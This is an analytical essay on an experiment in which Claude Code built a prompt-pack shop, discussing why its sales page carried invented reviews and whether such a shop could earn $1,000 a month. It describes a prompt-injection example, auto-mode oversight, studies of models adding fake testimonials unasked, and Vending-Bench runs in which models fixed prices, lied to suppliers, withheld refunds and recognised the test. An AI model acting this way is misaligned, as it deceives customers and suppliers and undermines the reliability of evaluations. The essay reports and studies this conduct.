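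Unintended effects of code are harder to guard against when they happen on other computers. Claude Code can't take back an email or a change to a company's database. The file that Mollick ran put a website online, and if a customer had paid before he removed the link, restoring a checkpoint would not have refunded the payment.

Backups can't undo the exposure of data such as passwords. A browser is usually logged in to the owner's email, and perhaps to a bank. The agent might open the wrong page by accident, or somebody might trick it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or a file, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. For example, a page about prompt packs could contain invisible instructions for any AI model reading it to open the user's inbox and copy the latest messages into a form. The hijacked Skill worked on the same principle.

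A dedicated folder limits the files that Claude Code can easily reach, but the agent can still run any command that the user could run, and the folder doesn't limit its use of the browser. Users who want stricter limits can turn on sandboxing, in which the operating system restricts the files and network connections that the agent's commands can use.

The most direct protection is manual mode, in which Claude Code asks for approval before it edits a file or runs a command. Someone who wanted hundreds of files would have had to approve many requests, and most people would probably stop reading them after the first twenty. Claude Code can work for 74 minutes without interruption only if the user gives up most of this supervision.

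### Claude Code in late 2026

Anthropic has since tried to reduce the interruptions while keeping the agent supervised. By late November 2026, new terminal sessions started in auto mode, in which a second model reviews most of the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Someone who repeated Mollick's command would no longer have to approve either every step or everything in advance, but they would be relying on one AI model to catch another's mistakes.

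Claude Code had also acquired a modest long-term memory, something Mollick had said AI lacked. It writes notes about the user's corrections and preferences, and at the start of each session it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever is less. An experimental feature called agent teams, which is off by default, runs several sessions at once with a shared list of tasks. Unlike subagents, the members of a team can send messages to one another, so ten of them writing prompts could ask one another who was covering a topic such as unpaid invoices. Anthropic still warned that instructions could disappear when Claude Code compacted a conversation.

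Auto mode would probably not have changed the claims on Mollick's shop website. Anthropic says the mode is meant to block an agent from going beyond its task, the use of untrusted computer systems, and prompt injection. Adding an invented review to a web page in the user's own folder is, in technical terms, an ordinary edit.

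## Why the sales page contained invented claims

The shop went online with fake reviews, although Mollick had not asked Claude Code to make anything up. These reviews are the only false claims he specifically identifies. They could not have been genuine, because the product was about an hour old and nobody had bought it.

The invented claims have three likely explanations. Claude may have imitated the sales pages in its training data, many of which include glowing testimonials. It may have written sample reviews to fill a space in the layout, as web designers often do, and nobody replaced them. Or the instruction to earn $1,000 a month may have led it to write whatever would sell. Mollick did not publish a log of the run, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave other models similar work.

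### Testimonials that nobody asked for

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) studied the situation closest to Mollick's. They asked 20 people who knew some web programming to use ChatGPT to build pages for an imaginary shoe company. Ten made a catalogue that showed the company's own shoe, The Schu, alongside well-known brands. The other ten made a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant then asked ChatGPT to revise the page twice, so that more customers would buy The Schu or join the newsletter.

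Participants had to state the goal, such as "We need to get more people to buy our product", and leave the design to ChatGPT. The researchers rejected submissions that mentioned particular buttons or colours, or that used words like "force", so that any tricks on the page would come from ChatGPT.

They then looked for deceptive designs, or dark patterns, which are website elements that mislead or pressure visitors. Six of the 20 first versions had any, and these were mild, such as putting the company's own shoe at the top. All 20 final versions had at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. Testimonials rose from none to 11, discounts from none to 18 and low-stock messages from none to seven. The company did not exist, so ChatGPT had invented all of this material.

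The average of five overstates how dishonest the pages were, because the researchers counted almost anything that steered customers. They included a bright border around The Schu, which is much easier to defend than an invented customer because a shop has every right to promote its own shoe.

The study also had no comparison group that asked for two revisions without a sales goal. ChatGPT may add more of everything whenever someone asks it to improve a page, so the goal may not explain the whole increase.

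ChatGPT gave only one real warning, that a newsletter box ticked in advance needed careful handling "to avoid negative reactions". Jan Gugenheimer, one of the researchers, found the lack of warnings worrying, as Heise's *Generated online stores* reported. Seventeen of the 20 participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their pages, and only four expressed concerns when the researchers asked about the morality of the design. One participant rated the design as morally fine while mentioning that it "invents fake reviews".

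The researchers also ran a small check on two other models, using five participants' prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final pages contained 22 deceptive designs, including two invented testimonials. ChatGPT had produced 30 from the same prompts, also including two testimonials. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash produced only five and no testimonials, but it sometimes failed to make the changes it had proposed. In one case, Claude told the user to consider legal compliance and ethics after it had built "several aggressive tactics" into the page.

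Three of those five sets of prompts had led ChatGPT to produce especially many deceptive designs. The check therefore shows that a Claude model could invent customers without being asked, but not how often it would. All three models also date from 2024, and Mollick used a much more capable one.

### The effect of a sales goal

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, isolated the effect of a business goal by generating each design only once. They asked four models for 15 standard parts of an online shop, such as a search box, a basket or a banner of current deals, and collected 1,080 components. The models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3, all from late 2024 or the first half of 2025.

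A third of the prompts gave no priority, a third listed rules of good usability, and a third listed business aims such as maximizing sales and the conversion rate (the share of visitors who buy). Designers examined every component and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them. The figure was 52.5% with no stated priority and 68.3% with the business aims, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. It was 46.7% with the usability rules, but that decrease from 52.5% could be due to chance.

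A profit goal therefore makes deceptive designs more common, but more than half of the components contained one even without that goal. The business prompts produced 210 more deceptive designs than the neutral ones. Most of these were visual, with 175 steering customers through colour or prominence, or hiding information from them. Only 31 used social or psychological pressure, such as false urgency.

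Chen and colleagues found no invented endorsements. They think this is because they asked for isolated components, such as a shopping basket, which have no natural place for an endorsement. Their 55.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would invent reviews for a complete shop.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test of newer models in a simulated second-hand market, where 100 agents bought and sold goods for their users. After 30 simulated days, the researchers put the model being tested in charge of 20 of the agents and ran the market for another week. They tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but none from Anthropic.

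Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The ordinary prompt included instructions for agents to pursue their user's financial interest, but also not to lie or invent items, photos or ratings. The second version added deadlines, such as three sales within five days, and repeated the instruction to sell only what they owned. The third contained orders to cheat, for instance by listing goods they did not have. The table gives the totals for all five models.

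| Instructions | Deals agreed by the tested sellers | Completed sales of items the seller never held | Share of deals completed with an unavailable or overstated item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 916 | 13 | 15.4% |
| With deadlines | 1,084 | 13 | 13.8% |
| With orders to cheat | 1,109 | 73 | 33.4% |

Most sales of nonexistent goods therefore came from agents that had been told to cheat. Under the ordinary instructions, the usual problem was an agent selling the same item twice. This is bad for the buyer, but it may be poor record-keeping more than deceit, because the simulated market didn't reserve an item after a seller accepted an offer.

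Deadlines made double promises more common. Agents' attempts to promise an item to more than one buyer rose by about half, from 71 to 107, while the sellers' deals rose by only 18%. But deadlines did not lead to more sales of goods the sellers had never held.

This is some evidence against the idea that pressure to earn money is enough to make an agent invent things. But Mollick's command didn't ban lying, which is an important difference. Wang and colleagues did not test agents with a profit goal and no ban on lying, so we can't tell from their results what the ban prevented.

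Models can also come under commercial pressure during training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches that simulated shoppers preferred. With the training method that included the shoppers' comments, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60% for one model and from 0.91% to 1.27% for the other.

The low starting rates may be more relevant to Mollick's shop than the increases. El and Zou gave their models real product descriptions from Amazon, and nearly all the pitches kept to them. Claude Code had no such material for its reviews. If a sales page is supposed to include reviews and there are no customers, the model must either leave them out or make them up.

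### Imitation and placeholder text

Krauß and colleagues attribute the deceptive designs to imitation of the web, where such designs are common. They cite a survey of 11,000 shopping websites that found deceptive designs on at least 11.1%. ChatGPT also used the language of online marketing, writing to one participant that it was applying "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof".

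But when Chen and colleagues compared their components with the same survey, they found that the models used a very different mix of deceptive designs from the average online shop. Social pressure, which includes low-stock messages and claims about other customers, made up 91% of the deceptive designs on the human-made sites and 14% of those from the models. The models relied much more on colour and layout. Some of the difference probably comes from comparing whole sites with separate components, and from how the two groups of researchers counted.

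A better version of the imitation theory is that a model copies the kind of page the request suggests. A request for more sales would produce a page like other hard-selling pages, while a request for a catalogue would produce a plain catalogue. That would fit the absence of testimonials in the first versions ChatGPT produced. It would also make imitation and the profit goal compatible explanations, since the goal affects what the model imitates. Mollick's request for an idea that would make him $1,000 a month with no work closely resembles an advertisement for a get-rich-quick course.

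*The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) provides direct evidence that invented reviewers spread as placeholder text. It found that models reuse a small set of names when they invent people. Claude models use Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen especially often. Opus 4.5, the model in Mollick's experiment, used the name Elena Vasquez in 30% of its answers to 30 requests for a fictional expert.

Brzozowski and Chung then searched the web for these names. They found Elena Vasquez among the sample reviewers in a ready-made testimonial section for websites. They also found both names among the supposed clients of a digital agency and of a cybersecurity company. The agency's page took its portraits from a service that supplies fake people for unfinished designs, so somebody may have forgotten to replace the sample data, but the page would look the same if somebody had wanted fake clients. These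 examples do not show how common the problem is.

ChatGPT's remarks to the shoe company's designers support both explanations. It advised one participant to "adjust the review text to reflect actual customer feedback if available", which implies the reviews were samples. It suggested loyalty points to another participant, "even if imaginary for now".

A placeholder is harmless only if somebody replaces it before the public sees the page. Mollick had told Claude Code that he would do nothing except run a program, so nobody was there to replace it. He doesn't mention any note asking him to supply real reviews. Even if Claude wrote the invented reviews as samples, they went online with the rest of the site.

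The studies suggest that the sales goal played a part, and they show that false reviews can appear even when nobody asks for them. They can't distinguish imitation from gap-filling, because both would produce the same page. Repeating Mollick's command a few dozen times with small changes would help identify the cause. If the fake reviews disappeared when he supplied three real customer comments, Claude was probably filling a gap. If they disappeared when he removed the $1,000 target but still asked for a shop, the target was probably responsible. None of these studies ran this test with a complete shop or a model from 2026.

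### Whether an honesty instruction would have helped

Mollick could have added a sentence telling Claude Code not to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues tested several such instructions in a follow-up study of 216 components from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Without one, 54.2% of comparable components contained a deceptive design.

A one-sentence instruction to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs lowered the share to 48.6%, and a list of six things to avoid lowered it to 45.8%. The share was lowest, at 38.9%, with a prompt that set out 12 human values, such as protecting users' privacy and economic interests. The researchers recommend prompts of this sort, but the differences between the conditions were not statistically significant. Only Gemini's results differed across the three prompts, while DeepSeek's were nearly the same with all of them.

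A general request for honesty may therefore do less than people expect, perhaps because a model doesn't classify a red "buy" button or a missing privacy notice as dishonest. An instruction like "this product has no customers yet, so don't include reviews" leaves much less room for interpretation. The ordinary prompt in BazaarBench was similarly specific, and the five models rarely sold goods they had never held. The task and models were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

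### Why Claude found the fake reviews only when Mollick asked for criticism

Mollick put the cheerful tone of Claude's first report on the site down to sycophancy, and that is probably part of the explanation.

The task may also have mattered. In the first report, Claude was playing visitors to the shop, who might ask what the pack contains, whether the price is clear and whether other people liked it. Fake reviews help a page do well on the last question if the visitor believes them. Asking for criticism instead directs attention to reasons for doubt.

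The models in the earlier studies behaved similarly. While ChatGPT was building shoe pages, it added testimonials without calling them deceptive. After the study, Krauß and colleagues asked it to invent new types of deceptive design, and it displayed a warning before producing eight. It could evidently connect such designs with possible harm, but it didn't do so when the request mentioned sales.

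An owner who asks an AI to "make sure everything works well", as Mollick did, is not asking it to check for false claims. It would have been safer to ask for a list of every factual claim on the site and the evidence for each. The list would have shown that the reviews had no evidence behind them.

An agent that finds a problem may still fail to fix it. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers told GPT-4o to make parts of websites less manipulative. It removed the code behind the suspected deceptive designs in 45% of cases, and sometimes added new deceptive designs. Opus 4.5 would probably do better, especially on a simple task like deleting a review, but the owner would still need to check the result.

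### Who answers for a fake review

Seventeen of the 20 participants in the shoe study held the person who prompted ChatGPT responsible for the finished page. Similarly, consumer law generally holds a business responsible for the reviews it uses to sell something.

Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule on consumer reviews and testimonials has prohibited businesses from creating testimonials by people who don't exist. It also prohibits a business from publishing a testimonial about its own product if it knew, or should have known, that the testimonial was fake. An owner could perhaps argue that he did not "create" a review that his agent wrote unprompted, but the second prohibition would still be a problem for him, because the owner of a shop with no customers should know that its reviews are fake.

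To impose fines, the FTC must also show that the business knew it was breaking the rule, or that the circumstances made this plain. The maximum fine in 2025 was just over $53,000 per violation, so a page with several invented reviewers could in theory cost far more than the shop was ever likely to earn. An owner who read Claude's critical report and kept selling would have found it very difficult to plead ignorance, because he would have had a written warning.

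In 2024 the FTC also accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for producing reviews, of giving users the means to deceive consumers. An order that December barred Rytr from offering such a feature, but the FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025, about two weeks before Mollick published his post. It concluded that its complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. A case against the maker of a general-purpose agent would presumably be harder, since Rytr had offered a feature specifically for reviews.

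European law doesn't depend on the seller's knowledge in the same way. Since May 2022, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned false consumer reviews and endorsements in all circumstances, so authorities don't have to prove that they misled anyone. Britain introduced a similar ban in April 2025, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Its Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, without going to court.

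Krauß and colleagues concluded that several of ChatGPT's designs broke European law. The fake reviews ChatGPT produced also violated OpenAI's usage policy, which barred customers from generating false online engagement such as comments and reviews.

### Downes's objection

Downes argued that the shop could make money only for someone willing to rip people off. If buyers pay because of claims about customers who don't exist, the income would be evidence that Claude Code can set up a small fraud, which is easier than setting up a business. Mollick conceded part of this point when he mentioned ignoring his conscience.

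Downes did not show that an honest version would fail. A new shop can admit that it has no reviews and give away ten prompts as a sample. Someone might have found the prompts worth $39.

Ordering agents to cheat in BazaarBench raised their average weekly earnings from $20 to $33, mostly because they sold goods they never had. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the figures, assuming that buyers who inspected an item before confirming the purchase would refuse it if it was missing or worse than described. On that assumption, the agents earned $17.65 without the orders and $18.18 with them, so almost all the benefit of cheating disappeared.

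Mollick's shop could not have let buyers read all 500 prompts before paying, because they could have copied the prompts without buying them. Buyers would also have had no easy way to check that a reviewer existed. Reviews probably matter more for a product that buyers can't inspect first than for a pair of shoes, which supports Downes's view that the expected income depended on deception.

One reader of One Useful Thing thought that putting such a site on sale would be a valid but unethical experiment. The obvious way to measure the effect of the reviews would be to send half the visitors to an honest page and half to the original, which would deceive the second half.

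## Whether the prompt shop could have earned $1,000 a month

At $39 a pack, the shop needed 26 sales a month to bring in $1,000. Payment companies also charge a fee. If it is 2.9% plus 30 cents per sale, the owner keeps $37.57 per pack and needs 27 sales, or 28 if the $20 Claude subscription counts as a business expense.

The prompt shop would need 27 sales a month, less than one a day, which may be why Mollick suspected he would reach $1,000. But customers who have bought the 500 prompts won't need them again. A subscription business keeps some of its customers from month to month, while the shop would have to find 27 new ones every month, or 324 a year.

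### Finding enough visitors

The number of visitors the shop needs depends on its conversion rate, which also determines how much the owner can pay to attract each visitor. At 2%, the shop makes one sale for every 50 visitors, so each visitor is worth a fiftieth of $37.57, or about 75 cents. An advertisement that costs more than that per click loses money.

| Conversion rate | Visitors needed for 27 sales | Visitors per day | Highest click price without a loss |
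|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,700 | 90 | $0.38 |
| 2% | 1,350 | 45 | $0.75 |
| 3% | 900 | 30 | $1.13 |

A 2% conversion rate is probably generous for an unknown shop. Shopify's *Turn Browsers Into Buyers* cites an estimate that 1.6% of visits to online shops worldwide ended in a purchase in the third quarter of 2025. Yottaa's *What Is a Good eCommerce Conversion Rate in 2026?* (2026) gives two trackers' averages, 1.70% and 2.66%, and puts the typical Shopify shop at about 1.4%. At 1.4%, the prompt shop would need about 1,930 visitors a month. These averages include well-known brands and returning customers, which a new prompt shop doesn't have. Its fake reviews might have raised its rate, though.

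Buying visitors through search advertising looks hopeless. WordStream's *2026 Google Ads Benchmarks* (2026) covers more than 13,000 campaigns that ran between April 2025 and March 2026, and the average click cost $5.42. Clicks in the shopping category averaged $4.14, but at that price the prompt shop would still have to convert 11% of its visitors to break even. In 19 of WordStream's 23 industries, the average advertiser paid more than $39 per conversion, which can be as little as a completed form.

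Facebook ads are much cheaper. Search Engine Land's *Facebook ad costs jump 21% in 2025, but still beat Google* (2025) gives an average of 70 cents a click in campaigns designed to bring people to a website, and 34 cents in the shopping category. Shopify's *Facebook Ads Cost*, which uses different data, gives an average of $1.09 for October 2026.

At 70 cents a click and a 2% conversion rate, the owner keeps about five cents per visitor. Earning $1,000 would take roughly 19,500 visitors and $13,600 of advertising. At 34 cents a click, it would take only about 2,430 visitors and $830 of advertising.

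People who click on a social media advertisement were usually looking at something else, and few of them buy. Elogic's *Ecommerce Conversion Rate by Industry* puts the conversion rate for paid social traffic at 0.5–1.0%. At that rate a visitor is worth between 19 and 38 cents, so even the 34-cent click loses money or earns a few cents. Yottaa and Elogic both sell services to online shops, and none of these figures is for prompt packs. Still, the shop would have to beat most of the figures by a wide margin for advertising to work.

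### Mollick's audience and everyone else's

An owner with an existing audience doesn't have to buy visitors. Elogic gives a conversion rate of 4.0–5.3% for people who arrive from an email, who have already chosen to hear from the sender. At 5%, 540 visitors are enough for 27 sales. In a hypothetical newsletter with 50,000 subscribers, about one in 93 would have to click the link.

The reader of One Useful Thing who doubted that anyone but Mollick could make $1,000 a month from the site probably had this advantage in mind. Another reader told him that he was "in a different orbit than the average Joe" and could no doubt sell many things, including a prompt library, but that ordinary people would find marketing and search rankings much harder than the post implied.

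The figures support these readers. Mollick could probably have made 27 sales in the first month by recommending the packs to his subscribers, though he would also have been vouching for the invented reviews. The second month would have been harder, because most interested subscribers would already have bought a pack or decided against it. Someone with no following would probably have fallen well short even in the first month.

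Mollick partly conceded this when he replied that success wasn't certain. Claude's proposed marketing plan might have helped, since social media posts and marketplace listings can bring visitors without advertising. But someone has to write the posts and answer the comments. If that took ten hours a month and the owner valued the time at $20 an hour, the work would cost $200 a month. With 1,350 visitors, that is about 15 cents each, which is affordable at a 2% conversion rate. With only 200 visitors, it is a dollar each.

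Other readers were less interested in Mollick's following than in how easily people could copy the shop. One wrote that a lasting business needs a "moat", something that stops other people from copying it as soon as they hear about it. Another claimed to know hundreds of people selling prompt packs and similar products that they had made with Claude in half an hour. (The comment doesn't say what any of them earned.)

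### Karpf's argument

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, gave the fullest version of this objection. He had not tried Claude Code, but he assumed for the sake of argument that it works as well as Mollick reported.

If Claude Code can build a shop that earns $1,000 a month, anyone can give it the same command. The agents will cluster around the same few ideas, so more nearly identical shops will compete for the same number of people who want a prompt pack. Karpf expected "infinite sellers and extremely finite buyers" and called the first $1,000 a novelty effect.

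A simple model shows how quickly the income would disappear. Suppose that 2,700 people buy a prompt pack each month and that *n* identical shops share them equally. After card fees, each shop's monthly income is

$$R = \frac{2700 \times 37.57}{n}$$

With 100 shops, each makes 27 sales and earns $1,014 a month. With 1,000 shops, each earns $101, and with 10,000, each earns $10 and makes a sale roughly every four months.

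People would presumably stop opening shops once the income no longer covered the cost of running one. If a shop needed $1,000 a month of programmers' and writers' time, the market in this example would support about 100 shops. If an agent cut that cost to $10, it would support about 10,000. In both cases, the typical owner would earn almost nothing after costs. Mollick built his shop cheaply with Claude Code, but all his competitors could do the same.

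This also means Karpf's argument gets stronger as Claude Code gets better. Mollick's reply about a capability threshold doesn't answer it, because Karpf's prediction depends on agents having crossed that threshold. Both could be right if the shop made $1,000 in its first month and very little by the summer. A commenter on Karpf's post thought the only way to make money in such a market was "being first and then getting out".

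### Price cuts and homemade prompts

So far every shop charges $39, but identical shops have a strong incentive to undercut one another. If one of 100 shops lowered its price to $38, it could in principle win all 2,700 buyers and take in nearly $99,000 that month after card fees. The others would have to follow. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and in its simplest form two sellers are enough to push the price down to the cost of supplying one more customer, which is close to zero for a downloadable file. The lowest workable price would be just above 31 cents, because at about 31 cents the card fee would take the whole payment.

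Prices rarely fall that far. One reader of One Useful Thing expected the value of paying someone to do any job to drop "probably by an order of magnitude". At a tenth of the original price, $3.90, the owner would keep $3.49 per sale. The 27 sales would then bring in $94, and the shop would need 287 to reach $1,000. The lower price would attract some extra buyers, but probably not ten times as many.

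Buyers could also skip the shop entirely. Another reader pointed out that once most people know Claude can write a prompt pack, the pack's value falls to the price of a $20 subscription, or to almost nothing if the free version can do it. This is especially true of prompts, because everyone who buys them already uses a chatbot that can write a substitute.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gives a general way to compare the costs of buying software and building it. The cost of buying includes the price, the work of connecting and administering the product, and the cost of being tied to its seller. The cost of building includes making the software, checking it, switching to it, hosting it and maintaining it, plus the expected cost of failures. A customer has reason to build when building costs less, after allowing for things that are hard to price, such as convenience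 and trust.

Checking and maintaining a self-built accounting system could easily cost more than a subscription, but a list of prompts needs no hosting and hardly any maintenance. Most customers would want only the ten prompts, out of 500, that suit their job. Someone who values an hour at $30 and spends 20 minutes asking an AI for those ten and trying them out has used $10 worth of time. But they would have to know what to ask for, and someone who knew that might not have wanted a prompt pack in the first place.

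Some evidence suggests that customers behave this way. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. The survey didn't measure how much spending this displaced, and purchased software's share of US investment still rose.

Stack Overflow, a free site where programmers answer one another's questions, may be a closer parallel to the prompt shop, since an AI model can write the same kind of text on request. People asked 986 new questions there in September 2026, down 99.1% from the monthly level in 2022, although the decline started years before ChatGPT.

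### Where Karpf's argument could fail

The model makes three assumptions that are not quite true: buyers can see every shop, the packs are all the same, and the number of buyers stays fixed.

Many buyers would never compare shops. The reader who expected the price to fall to that of a subscription thought that, in January 2026, probably only a minority knew they could ask an AI for a prompt pack, and that many of the rest might pay $39. Someone who follows a link to one shop doesn't know that 9,999 others exist, so the price could stay high for a long time. The shops would then compete to be the one that person sees. If each converts 2% of its visitors, it can afford to bid up to 75 cents for a click, and the bidding could continue until the advertising platform has most of the profit, even if the price stays high.

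Reputation is harder for competitors to match. One reader would not have valued a hundred prompts from Claude, but thought it would be different if Mollick picked out the seven he had found very useful. Other sellers could copy those seven prompts in a minute, but they would lack the months of use that led Mollick to choose them and his readers' trust in his judgement. That selection would be a good product, but Mollick would have to make it himself, and he had asked for a business that needed no work from him.

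Karpf's claim that agents cluster around the same ideas is plausible but untested. Claude models do tend to repeat themselves, for example by reusing the same names for experts they invent. But Mollick answered three questions before Claude Code chose a product, and other people's answers might have led it to a different one. A pack for veterinary receptionists hardly competes with one for estate agents. Each niche is also a much smaller market, though, so specialization helps only if there are at least 27 buyers for every shop in the niche.

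A good idea can still do well in a crowded market. The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026) describes Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app. He spent five weeks building a prototype of a news reader with AI tools and two more preparing it for release, and it made about $500 in profit. He then made Stampa, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, in about a week and released it in May 2026. By late July it had earned about $3,000, or more than $1,000 a month.

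The same person built both apps with AI tools, and the one that took less work earned six times as much. The idea, or luck, apparently mattered more than the building. Pérez is also a programmer whom a journalist chose to write about, so his results are weak evidence of what an average newcomer would earn.

### Karpf's forecast against the 2026 figures

Karpf turned his argument into a month-by-month forecast. In the first month, a few of Mollick's less scrupulous readers would make $1,000 per site and boast about it on social media. In the second, millions of copies would appear and the prompt pack would stop making money. In the third, people would write essays about the worsening internet, and in the fourth, Anthropic and Google would announce paid agents to help people find real products among the junk. The later steps are closer to satire than to prediction, but data can test the claim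 about sellers and buyers.

Most of the evidence comes from app stores, which keep much better records than the open web. The figures are a rough guide to what happened to small digital products in general. They include apps that people built without AI, and an app is harder to launch than a web page, partly because Apple reviews each one.

The number of sellers did rise sharply. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates, according to The Star, that about 560,000 new apps appeared in Apple's App Store in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 1.12 million, well above the previous peak of about 890,000 in 2016. That is still far fewer than millions of copies suddenly appearing in a single month.

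Karpf was right about the direction, but the rise had also begun before he wrote. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike in new iOS apps* reported 60% more new apps in December 2025 than in the previous December. Tilley (2026), in *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, reported an 84% increase for the first quarter of 2026.

As he expected, buyers did not keep up. Total App Store downloads rose by only 2% in the first half of 2026. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) grouped new apps by month of release and measured how much each group was used in its first three months. They counted ratings on Apple's store, and downloads on Google's store for Android phones and Chrome's store for browser extensions. Between 2024 and 2025, total use of new apps was roughly flat on the Apple and Android stores and fell on the Chrome store, where it had already been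 falling.

During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps that got fewer than ten ratings in three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Suppose, for illustration, that 40,000 apps came out in one month at the start of the year and 60,000 in one month at the end. The number reaching ten ratings would have been 8,400 in both cases, which is 21% of the first group and 14% of the second. The extra 20,000 apps would not have increased the number that found even a small audience, much as in Karpf's picture of a fixed group of buyers.

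Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations but can't tell which is right. The additional apps may be poor, or people may have too little attention to discover them. A good, honest prompt pack could still stand out if low quality is the problem, but if attention is scarce, it would go unnoticed along with the bad ones.

Books may be a better comparison for a product that consists entirely of text, and the evidence on them supports Karpf less. Demirer and colleagues cite the economists Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that AI models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, but many books with small readerships together benefited readers. Demirer and colleagues looked for the same effect in the app stores and did not find it.

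Karpf's strongest claim was that the income would vanish within two months. RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2026*, which draws on data from more than 115,000 apps, shows a much smaller change. In the report, 17% of newly launched apps reached $1,000 in monthly recurring revenue within their first two years, down from 19% in the previous edition. The share that reached $10,000 fell from 5.3% to 4.6%.

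These figures can't rule out a later collapse, because many of the apps came out before the surge and had two years to reach the target. They do suggest that the number of paying customers isn't completely fixed. AI Productivity's *AI Apps Earn 41% More Per Payer but Churn 30% Faster* reports from the same company's data that monthly launches rose from about 2,000 in January 2022 to more than 14,700 in January 2026. If the share of apps reaching $1,000 fell only slightly while launches multiplied, more apps must have been reaching it. But some of the growth in launches may just reflect more developers using RevenueCat, and apps from before 2020 still took 69% of subscription revenue.

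The typical result is more relevant than the trend to someone copying Mollick's experiment. A year after launch, the typical app was earning about $72 a month, according to RevenueCat. Apps in the top quarter earned at least $429, and those in the top tenth earned at least $2,574. The prompt shop would have to sell about two packs a month to earn $72. It had some advantages over these apps, including a higher price than many of them and no app store commission. But most of the apps' developers had presumably kept improving and promoting them during that year, and Mollick's command ruled out his doing either.

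## What simulated businesses show

Mollick's shop never had a customer, and testing hundreds of such shops on real people would be slow and expensive. Several research groups have built simulated markets instead. They give an agent starting money and a set of tools, let it trade for simulated months, and score it on what it has at the end. Every model faces the same conditions, so the scores are comparable.

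### A year with a vending machine

The best-known test of this kind is Vending-Bench, made by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reported that every model had some runs that went off course. Models misread delivery dates, forgot orders or fell into "meltdowns" from which they rarely recovered. A full context window did not seem to be the cause.

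Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second, harder version. The agent starts with $500 and has a year to run one vending machine in San Francisco, which costs $2 a day. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the weekday, the season, the weather and the price. Some suppliers overcharge or try bait-and-switch tactics, reliable ones can go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs added these problems after running real vending machines, including in *Project Vend* with Anthropic.

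In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average final balance of $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478, as Inc. reported. By mid-November Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515, according to the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 (*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon's profit was about $1,330 a month, so the best models now beat Mollick's $1,000 target in the simulator. Opus 4.6, which came out a month after his experiment, made about $630 a month.

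These profits leave out the cost of running the model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that a simulated year cost $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with the slightly less profitable GPT-6 Sol. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, nearly four times the best score. The estimate does not come from a person actually playing for a year.

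Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models in late 2026, came only 12th, with $9,628. It recognised the test and recalled from the published paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It treated supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints as possible tricks. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought this caution explained only part of the poor result. It still makes the benchmark harder to interpret, because an agent that recognises a simulation may perform better or worse in a real shop.

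### Refunds, lies and price cartels

Opus 4.6 earned some of its money dishonestly. It colluded with rivals on prices, lied to suppliers and promised customers refunds that it did not pay. In one case it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it.

Later Claude models were inconsistent. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the only remaining misconduct was price-fixing, which was less common than before, but the model also earned less. This doesn't prove that honesty lowered its earnings, since the model may have forgotten more. At its highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to compact its context more than twice as often.

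Opus 5, released that summer, set a new record. In the competitive version, where several agents run machines at the same location, it proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers. In one run it told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it actually had. In another, after its supplier refused a discount, it told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the competing supplier matched them.

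Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This matters because models often misremember prices. By that standard GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it outscored every Claude model, so dishonesty evidently wasn't necessary for a high score.

The instructions tell the agent that it will be "judged solely" on its final balance, a pressure similar to the one Mollick's $1,000 target put on Claude Code. Like the invented reviews, the lies about prices were evidence the model made up to persuade somebody, so they are a closer parallel than a sale of nonexistent goods would be. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* rightly cautions that a simulation doesn't prove a model would do the same in a live business.

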